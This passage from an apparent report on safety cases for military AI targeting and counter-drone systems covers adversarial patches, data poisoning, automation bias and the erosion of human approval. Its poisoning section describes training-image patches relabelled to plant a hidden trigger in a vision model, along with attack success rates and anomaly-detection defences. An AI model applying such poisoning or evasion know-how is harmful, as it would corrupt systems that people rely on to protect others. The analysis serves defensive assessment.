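A contractor can also train the software to withstand deceptive inputs, and *ARMOR* reports large improvements against a small range of attacks. With its training method, the detector kept a confidence of 0.75 in the patched car, compared with 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning, which is extra training on images from the setting. In another test, which used palm-sized model cars moving fast enough to blur the image, the method gave 0.59, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning and 0.11 for the undefended detector.

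The National Academies found that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, and that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. A contractor should therefore keep some kinds of deception out of training and use them only in the test. If the same patches appear in both, a good score shows only that the software has learned those patches.

A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can go further by inventing new deceptions and watching how the system reacts, as the real drone unit would. If a red team of five finds no deception that works in a month of trying, the safety case can cite that effort, but an enemy with more people, more time or a captured copy of the system might still succeed.

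### Records that confirm themselves

The slow half of the loop can produce errors without any enemy action if a record stores the system's guesses as facts. This can easily happen in *battle damage assessment*, the work of finding out what a strike hit and what it did. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes commanders who judge the effects of a strike through the same data systems that informed the decision, and so infer the outcome instead of observing it. The essay is an opinion piece without case data, but an invented example shows how the error would grow.

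A decision-support system identifies buildings as command posts by their radio traffic, and it is right about 80 times in 100. After each strike, an analyst checks whether the traffic has stopped. It has stopped in all 100 cases, because a strike also silences a building that was not a command post, such as a taxi office. The analyst therefore records 100 command posts destroyed, although only about 80 of the buildings were command posts.

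The check would have given the same result for either kind of building, so it could not show which kind the strike had hit. Each building struck still has an 80 per cent chance of having been a command post, but the system's recorded accuracy is now 100 per cent. If the contractor retrains the system on that record, the training data will include the radio patterns of 20 taxi offices labelled as command posts.

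The remedy is to check the record against evidence that would be different if the system had been wrong, such as wreckage, photographs from the ground or accounts from people who were there. Investigators can visit a sample of sites, but it has to be random, because the sites that are easiest to reach may differ from the rest. If they visit 30 randomly chosen sites from a long series of strikes and find that six were not command posts, the true error rate probably lies between 8 and 39 per cent. That range is wide, but it rules out the perfect score in the record.

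Software agents can create such records without anyone filling in a form. Richard and colleagues describe a fictional agent that maintains the picture of the sea around a group of warships. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its earlier inferences and the observations without marking which is which. It also chooses which sensors to query, so an error may persist because the agent never requests the data that would correct it.

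At the airfield, each cycle of this loop takes a month. Suppose bad weather puts ten false "hostile" entries in the log, and retraining on them leads to six more the following month. The gain is 0.6, so the total number of false entries levels off at 25. If the contractor's data lead keeps half of the unconfirmed entries out of the training data, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the gain falls to 0.3 and the total to about 14.

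### Poisoned data

An enemy can also corrupt the examples that software learns from, which is called *data poisoning*. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images "military truck", aiming to make the software label other patched vehicles as trucks later.

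The attack worked at most 10 per cent of the time with 20 per cent of the training images poisoned, and up to 52 per cent of the time with 40 per cent poisoned. Poisoning 40 per cent also made the software worse at ordinary images. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100, fell from 94.2 to 71.5. Testers would probably notice a drop that large if they had a clean set of test images.

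For the airfield, a side effect of the attack may matter more than the attack itself. The software often mistook clean images for trucks, in many cases as often as it did patched ones, and Liezenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels partly caused this. A self-confirming log has the same pattern of errors, with harmless objects recorded as hostile month after month.

The share of poisoned data in the experiment looks impractically high for a large public dataset, but a local log is more exposed because the enemy flies most of the drones it records. The enemy could not change the log's labels directly, but would not need to if the software was already assigning the wrong ones. The National Academies describe an inherent trade-off in retraining on operational data, which keeps a model current but also gives the enemy some influence over what it learns.

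Anomaly detection offers partial protection. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that compresses and rebuilds each image, then looks for the area it rebuilt worst, since an artificial patch tends to be rebuilt poorly. Given one patched and one clean image from the military set, it would rate the patched one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time.

Half of the images in that test had a patch, which makes the task look easier than it would be in service. Suppose only one image in 100 has a patch, and the program catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the clean images. Out of 1,000 images it would flag 108, but only nine of those would have a patch. Because the program looks for visible patches, it would also pass an ordinary picture of the air ambulance labelled "hostile drone". Someone would need an independent record of what the object was to find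 that mistake.

### What a safety case can claim

The evidence can support narrow claims about each half of the sensor loop, but not a general claim that the airfield system resists deception. Each narrow claim comes with a sign that would show it is failing.

| Half of the loop | Claim | Sign that the claim is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Live deception | For each listed type of harmless object or decoy, the false-alert rate is below 0.1 per cent, based on 3,000 independent tracks of that type | Radar and cameras disagree more often than in the trial, or false alerts cluster in one type of object |
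| Monthly retraining | Every "hostile" entry in the training data has confirmation from a source outside the system | The confirmed share of the log falls, or a random sample of engagements has more errors than the log shows |

Disagreement between sensors is the quickest of these signs and can appear within a single shift. It would not reveal a deception that made both sensors agree, so the airfield also needs to count false alerts. If the true false-alert rate is 0.1 per cent, 1,000 harmless tracks would produce four or more false alerts only about 2 per cent of the time, so four would be a sensible point to suspend the claim. The airfield cannot take that count from the engagement log alone, because the log may have recorded them as hostile drones.

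## Operator loops: trust, over-reliance and loss of skill

The engagement log can hide false alerts, so the airfield relies on its operator to notice them. She compares each recommendation with the camera picture and rejects those that look wrong. How many she catches depends on how closely she looks, and that depends on how accurate the software has seemed so far.

### How trust reduces checking

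*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert came. In the operator loop, an operator trusts the software more when it is accurate, and so checks it less. She then misses mistakes that would have lowered her trust.

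In the earlier example, the software made 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and the share the operator caught fell from 90 to 60 per cent. She would then see 12 mistakes instead of 18, so the software would seem to her to have improved by a third.

The gain depends on how strongly she reacts to what she sees. Suppose her catch rate drops by four percentage points for each one fewer mistake she sees per 1,000 recommendations. A month of tiring night shifts lowers her catch rate by five points, so she sees one fewer mistake. Her catch rate then falls by another four points, then 3.2, and so on. The gain is 0.8, so the original five-point drop grows to 25 points. Her catch rate settles at 65 per cent, and seven mistakes per 1,000 recommendations get through.

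Outside reports weaken this loop, provided they reach the operator and not only the contractor. If she later hears about half of the mistakes she missed, for instance because a patrol finds the wreck of a friendly drone, the gain falls to 0.4 and the total loss to about eight points.

Even an operator who checks everything can easily trust the software too soon. Fifty correct recommendations in a row rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent, which is three times the software's true error rate.

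### How false alerts reduce trust

False alarms have the opposite effect. The port in the previous section would have about 25 false alarms a day from recreational boats, or about 9,000 for every real attack if attacks come once a year. An operator who dismisses every alert without checking it will be right almost every time, but she will also dismiss the real attack. Because she doesn't check, she doesn't find out which alerts were true, so her distrust lasts too.

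*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an algorithm's advice and relying on one's own judgement, even when the evidence supports the algorithm. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. They do not attribute the rejection to earlier false alerts, so the case shows the harm that rejecting good advice can do, but not how the distrust arose.

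Engineers can reduce false alerts by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real threats. An operator who has learned to wait for an alert will miss them too.

### How unused skill fades

To catch a mistake, an operator has to look at the picture and then recognise what is wrong. Suppose that at first she looks properly at 95 per cent of recommendations and recognises 95 per cent of the mistakes she looks at. She then catches about 90 per cent of all mistakes. As her trust grows, she looks properly at only 68 per cent of recommendations and catches 65 per cent of mistakes.

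An operator's ability to recognise mistakes fades more slowly. When she leaves identification to the software, she gets less practice at telling a drone from a bird. If she recognises only 70 per cent of mistakes after a year, her catch rate is about 48 per cent.

Operators can become attentive again overnight after an accident, but they will not have regained the skill they lost. After a near miss with the air ambulance, the commander can order them to examine every picture from the next shift. But at 70 per cent recognition, six mistakes per 1,000 would still get through, three times as many as at the start. A safety case that relies on operators to take over when the software fails therefore needs evidence of how well they can do the job without it.

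### An experiment with the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, none of them taking part as soldiers, who had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

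They expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. The results fit that pattern. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, so the decline is based on relatively few people.

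Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because some of the advice was right and participants who were guessing had good reason to take it. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent.

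Those percentages are too low for use in a safety case because they include trials where the advice was correct. Its author needs to know how often people follow wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues put that figure at 8.3 per cent for cadets, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1, and 18.2 per cent for the public.

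They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer, and so had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with such advice, and the analysis includes nearly all of them (516).

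It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped, and West Point does teach cadets about AI. But the cadets were also better at the practice task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The two surveys were also three years apart. Background in AI had no clear effect on whether a participant followed wrong advice. The difference between the groups is good evidence that automation bias varies between populations, but weak evidence that a course in AI reduces it.

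### Serving soldiers

Experiments with serving personnel have found more reluctance to rely on AI than over-reliance on it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI targeting aid already in military use. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. The gap was widest where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

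The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It does not measure the share of bad recommendations that operators catch, because someone who approves fewer strikes may be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike. It also does not show how the same people would behave after months of accurate recommendations.

Other exercises also found that people do not simply defer to AI. In a crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes, technology and regional experts wanted to know the AI's reasons before they trusted it, and they weighed its advice against advice from the people around the table. The Australian Army Research Centre ran simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that users may not always consider a decision aid's data. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* drew on crisis games with experienced national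 security players, but those games varied what players knew about a rival's AI, so they are more relevant to the crisis loop.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measures the loop gain. In the aircraft task, participants learned whether they were right only in the practice rounds, before they received any advice, so their trust had little chance to grow with experience. They also had to answer first, whereas the airfield operator sees the software's recommendation before she decides. Answering first may have protected them from automation bias, in which case the experiments understate the risk for systems that show the recommendation first.

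The closest evidence on how trust grows comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in a medical informatics journal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports the first part of the loop, in which good performance reduces checking, but applying it to soldiers means extrapolating from other kinds of work. Someone still needs to observe the same operators for weeks or months to find out how far their checking falls.

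Evidence of lost skill is thinner. A former US deputy assistant secretary of defence argues in *Just Security* that regular use of generative AI may erode the thinking skills that national security depends on. Ryan, a retired Australian general, cites civilian research from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that links chatbots to less critical thinking, but he describes the evidence as inconclusive. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) discuss US Army experiments with generative AI in planning and command exercises, and call the technology's true effect on human cognition "unexplored".

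Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI more where their own skill is weakest. Horowitz and Kahn found that the chance of participants switching their answer after AI advice fell by about one percentage point for each additional practice aircraft they had identified correctly. Kahn and colleagues found no clear effect of practice scores on following wrong advice, though their sample was smaller. War on the Rocks reports that students in planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College saw little need for a language model in their own specialty, but one was keener to use it in an unfamiliar field. A planner is also less likely to notice a mistake in an unfamiliar field.

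Good results from an AI system can speed up planners' loss of practice. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes an experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute, 97 per cent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Such figures give a headquarters reason to let the system draft every plan. But the vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. If planners stop drafting, the headquarters may run short of people who can finish the system's plans.

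### When the rules create the reliance

In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down allied aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and distinguished friends from enemies. Human failures also contributed, and the organisation's established practice favoured the automatic settings.

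An operator can follow such a practice without trusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with a biased operator. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets recommended by the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

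An author therefore has to find out whether operators are free to reject a recommendation, and what happens to them when they do. If operators must fill in a form and call headquarters to reject a recommendation but can approve one with a single click, better training will not help much. The remedy is to change the procedure, which only the commander can do.

### Training and feedback

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The aim is *trust calibration*, or matching how much people rely on a system to how accurate it is.

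The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results suggest it could help, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction could make sceptics overconfident. They compared different people and did not train anyone, so this possibility still needs testing. The airfield could measure each operator's catch rate before and after a course, and again a few months later.

Operators also need to hear about their mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, and share performance figures with the specialists who keep testing the system. In the worked example above, informing the operator of half the mistakes she had missed cut the gain from 0.8 to 0.4. That makes feedback one of the easier remedies, provided the reports come from evidence outside the software's own log.

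### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Explanations can reduce distrust. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between strikes based on information from the AI and those based on information from intelligence officers. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* adds that explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues, discussing a 2025 review of automation bias, warn that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are simplistic or too hard to follow, especially among people with little background in AI.

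These findings are compatible, because an explanation can make people accept both correct and incorrect advice more often. Suppose operators approve 833 of the 980 correct recommendations (85 per cent) and two of the 20 wrong ones (10 per cent). After the contractor adds explanations, they approve 931 of the correct ones (95 per cent) and four of the wrong ones (20 per cent). Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to approve a wrong recommendation compared with rejecting a correct one. An author who measured only acceptance would not see that wrong approvals had doubled.

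An explanation is most likely to help if it gives the operator something to check. For example, "Radio link on a drone frequency, no friendly flight plan" gives her two facts she can confirm, while "Resembles known hostile drones" encourages her to agree without checking anything.

Displaying the software's uncertainty could direct the operator's attention to doubtful cases. Larwood and colleagues point out that AI systems routinely lack the techniques to estimate this uncertainty. Where a system has them, testers should compare its stated confidence with the results. If the software gives 100 labels a confidence of 90 per cent, about 90 should prove correct. Confidence can stop matching accuracy once the enemy changes its methods, because a good decoy may receive the wrong label with high confidence.

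General assurances about a system also affect how people use it. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That is reasonable outside the laboratory, where more testing usually means better advice, but in the experiment the advice was no more likely to be correct when the adviser was described as extensively tested. A safety case can have the same effect, since operators who hear that a system has passed may check it less closely than the case assumes.

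### Practice without the software

None of the experiments above tested whether regular unaided practice preserves skill. The argument for such practice is that skill fades with disuse, so people who keep identifying aircraft themselves should lose less of the ability.

The airfield could hide the software's label on one recommendation in ten until the operator has recorded her own. This gives her practice and lets the airfield track her skill. But it takes time, and the airfield has less than three minutes to deal with a drone. The commander could limit it to quiet periods or recorded tracks, although results from recorded tracks may overstate the skill of an operator who knows that nothing is at stake.

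### "A human approves every strike"

This statement can stay true while the protection it implies disappears, because a human has approved every strike whether the operator lets through two of the 20 wrong recommendations, seven or all 20. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that people may over-rely on military AI and hand over their judgement, so it is a mistake to locate the main risks in the technology itself.

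Evidence could support a claim such as "operators reject at least 90 per cent of wrong recommendations". To support it with 95 per cent confidence, operators would have to reject 29 out of 29 wrong recommendations, or 45 out of 46, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean tracks. If 20 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it would take about 1,450 recommendations for 29 wrong ones to appear, or 145 shifts at ten recommendations a shift. One cycle of the operator loop takes one to four weeks, so an operator's rejection rate could change several times before the test ended, and the average would not describe her at any point. Testers therefore have to plant wrong recommendations to get an answer in time.

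The catch rate alone is not enough, because an operator could reach 100 per cent by rejecting everything. The claim needs several measurements:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate, by type of object | Confirm a random sample of recommendations with outside evidence | The operator's trust may no longer match the software |
| Catch rate | Share of planted wrong recommendations that she rejects | A fall suggests over-reliance or lost skill |
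| Wrong rejections | Share of correct recommendations that she rejects | A rise suggests distrust |
| Unaided accuracy | Share of objects that she identifies before seeing the software's label | A fall suggests lost skill |
| Attention | Time that she spends on the camera picture | A fall is an early warning, but not proof, of less checking |

The software's error rate comes first because operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined level of performance, as Richard and colleagues point out. The airfield's contractor retrains the software every month, so an operator's trust may be based on a version no longer in use. The results should also cover each operator separately, since a good average can hide one person who checks nothing.

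A second approver helps only if that person checks independently. Two operators who each catch 65 per cent of mistakes would together catch about 88 per cent if their misses were unrelated. If the second usually agrees with the first, the combined rate stays close to 65 per cent.

The approval record is a poor substitute for these measurements. If the operator approves every correct recommendation and her catch rate falls from 90 to 65 per cent, her approval rate rises only from 98.2 to 98.7 per cent. A commander who reads the monthly figures would see almost no change, even though she is approving more than three times as many mistaken recommendations.

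## Command loops: delegation and shorter decision times

A commander who sees an approval rate of 98.7 per cent has reason to question the approval step, which ties up trained people and slows every engagement but changes the outcome in only 1.3 per cent of cases. Dropping the step delegates the decision to the software. Delegation can also move a decision down the chain of command, as when a shift operator takes over an approval that used to need an officer. In either case, the software or the operator may already have been making much of the decision before anyone ordered the change.

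### How delegation grows without an order

In a hypothetical headquarters, a decision-support system recommends targets and one officer reviews them. A proper check takes her 90 seconds, in which she looks at recent imagery, reads the source reports and searches for protected sites nearby, so she can check 40 recommendations an hour. If the software produces 100 an hour, she has 36 seconds for each. She can keep to the full check and leave 60 recommendations an hour waiting, which builds a queue of 480 by the end of an eight-hour shift, or she can let those 60 through unchecked.

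Suppose a reviewer receives 100 recommendations an hour, of which two are wrong on average, and a full check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If she could fully check all 100, one mistake would get through every five hours. If she has time to check only 40 and passes the other 60 unchecked, about 1.3 mistakes get through every hour, more than six times as many. She could instead shorten every check to 36 seconds, but how many mistakes she would catch is unknown until someone measures it.

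Headquarters could put three officers on each shift, since 100 full checks take two and a half hours of work. It could also have the software send the officer the most doubtful cases first. If the 40 most doubtful recommendations included three-quarters of the wrong ones, checking only those would reduce missed mistakes to 0.65 an hour. But the software would then choose which targets a person checks, which is a further delegation.

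The number of recommendations she gets also depends on how fast she works. Suppose the software can supply as many as headquarters asks for, and she starts at 40 an hour. In one busy week she clears 50 an hour by cutting each check to 72 seconds. Nothing visibly goes wrong, so for each extra recommendation she clears per hour, headquarters asks for another 0.8 per hour the following month. The loop gain is 0.8, so the original increase of 10 eventually grows to 50. Without anyone ordering shorter checks, she ends up clearing 90 an hour, with 40 seconds for each.

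No public study has measured this gain in a real headquarters. There is some evidence that the supply of targets can jump. Arab News relays reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day after their forces adopted machine-learning systems. This figure is second-hand and covers only targets produced, so it can't be used to work out how review time changed.

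Rushed checking can lead a commander to remove the approval step. With full checks, the officer catches 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. When she has time to check only 400 of the 1,000, she catches about seven. A commander who then evaluates the step will correctly find that it misses most mistakes, and may decide that it isn't worth the delay, even though it misses most of them because the checking was rushed.

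Complaints and reports of civilian harm could slow this loop only if somebody collects them and traces them to the recommendation. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes a May review by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that civilian-harm staff had left or moved to other jobs and that funding for a data platform on such harm had ended. A witness from Amnesty International told a congressional hearing in September that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. A month without complaints is therefore poor evidence that faster approvals are safe.

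### Orders and habits

*Formal delegation* happens through an order or the rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom a force may fire. It has a date and an author, and a commander can withdraw it. *Habitual delegation* happens when people keep going through the procedure but stop doing the work it is meant to involve.

At the airfield, delegation is formal if an order lets one person approve engagements at night. It is habitual if the order still requires two people but the second now agrees without looking at the camera picture. As the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the September hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A contractor who reads the orders would still conclude that the two-person rule is in force.

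Approval times are a simple way to look for people approving without checking. If a proper check takes at least 90 seconds and half of all approvals arrive within 20, people are skipping the check, whatever the orders require. A slow approval doesn't show that the reviewer checked, since they may have been busy with something else. Planting errors, as in the operator loop, can settle whether reviewers are checking.

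### What American policy covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on delegating the use of force to machines. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank them.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
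- An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

The US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for that judgment.

If the airfield were American, its counter-drone system would count as semi-autonomous, because the operator approves each engagement. A version that fires unless she stops it would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against urgent or massed attack, if they target equipment and not people.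 No senior review would therefore be needed to replace the operator's approval of each engagement with a power to veto it, although the ordinary acquisition and legal reviews would still apply.

Habitual delegation is harder to fit into these categories. An operator who approves every recommendation in two seconds is still formally running a semi-autonomous system. A critic could argue that she no longer has the control over target selection that the definition requires, but the Department gives no test for when that control is lost.

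The monitoring rules have a similar gap. Before fielding a weapon that goes through senior review, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its operating environment, data inputs and use. A fall in checking time is a change in use, but the more general rule, which also applies to weapons exempt from senior review, mentions only changes in the design and the operating environment. Even basic monitoring is uncertain in practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment.

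The directive covers only weapons, so it may leave out much of the software that speeds up decisions. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

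That statement is about formal delegation. The announcement gives no figure for how many options a commander will receive or how long a person needs to check one, and without those numbers nobody can estimate the pressure to approve by habit. The agents may also be hard to oversee. A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

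CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The tools that set the pace of decisions would then fall under the same policy as the weapons. Until the Department decides whether to do this, a safety case author who wants to rely on the directive should ask in writing whether it applies to their system.

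The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but Defense News was still citing the 2023 version on 16 September. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire that starts with a recommendation from a decision-support system. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a bill that would write the human-judgement rule into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

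Pressure for speed also affects decisions about which systems to field. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The memo does not change the rules for using the systems in operations, but it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A safety case should therefore list a fall in checking time as a material change before the system enters service, because officials may not see it as one later. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that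 Hegseth has since reissued the memo, so safety case authors should work from the corrected text.

### The British debate

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (1 June 2026) relays a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Semafor did not report a change of policy.

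The official's argument is about what an enemy will do. Even if it is right, it doesn't make a British system more accurate, so a safety case would still need evidence on how often the system selects the wrong target when nobody approves the choice. Formally dropping the approval requirement would have one advantage for whoever writes the case, because it would set a clear date from which the old evidence no longer applies.

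### Speed in the Iran war

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, has confirmed that his forces used AI tools to process large volumes of data. According to Arab News, he said the tools helped commanders make better decisions faster than the enemy could respond, and cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both statements can be true, but if those seconds include the human review, the person deciding cannot check much.

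On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes commercial satellite images showing walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

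A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime. The United States has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg in September, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials said that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school, and that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If properly checking each target took one analyst two hours, checking them all would take more than 250 eight-hour shifts, though planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.

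The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps planners choose targets. These staff expected it to flag old or conflicting information. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

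The AI's role in the strike remains unclear. War on the Rocks reports that an algorithm identified the target, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The database already listed the site as a military facility, so software that only passed on the entry could have led to the same strike. In mid-September, Arab News wrote that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Because the investigation has not been published, nobody outside the government can tell how long anyone spent checking the school's entry.

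If the officials are right, Minab is evidence that a faster pace reduces checking. It is weaker evidence for a loop that builds up over months, because an order set the pace on the first day of the war. The reliance on Maven looks more like habitual delegation, since staff trusted the software to do a check that its maker says it was not meant to do.

Palantir has since built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such tools might catch the next outdated entry, but they also move another check from people to software. A safety case that relies on them needs evidence of how many outdated entries they miss.

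### The case for delegation

In a massed attack, there may not be enough time for a human to approve every engagement. Suppose 20 drones approach the airfield together and take 167 seconds to arrive from the edge of radar range. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each can decide on 11 of them, and the other nine arrive before she can decide on them. To decide on all 20, she could spend at most about eight seconds on each, even if jamming and interception took no time. A second operator would help, but an enemy can probably add drones more cheaply than the airfield can train operators.

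Communications may also fail. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. Without the link, a machine can only follow instructions it was given earlier, and if those are to abandon every attack, the troops the machine was protecting could die.

People also make mistakes that software doesn't. They get tired, and they reject correct recommendations. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations to engage are wrong. An alert operator stops 18 of those but also rejects 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, so she prevents 18 wrongful engagements and leaves 49 hostile drones alone. Whether her check saves lives depends on what those drones carry and what the 18 engagements would have hit. The Department of Defense makes a related point in Directive 3000.09, which says that minimising failures does not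 mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

These arguments are strongest where the enemy sets the deadline. The airfield has 167 seconds because of how fast the drones fly. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the American plan created the shortage of time. A planner could argue that surprise matters and that hitting many targets at once stops the enemy from dispersing, which is a good reason to hurry a strike on a missile launcher but a weaker one for a building.

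An enemy could also exploit delegated defence. Gallego warns that adversaries might deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths so that host countries restrict American use of their bases. A system that fires without waiting for approval would be a convenient target for an enemy trying to cause such incidents by deception.

### Limits that answer the risk

A **cap on rate** stops the volume of recommendations from eating into the check. With n reviewers and a check that takes t seconds, the software may present at most

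3,600 × n / t

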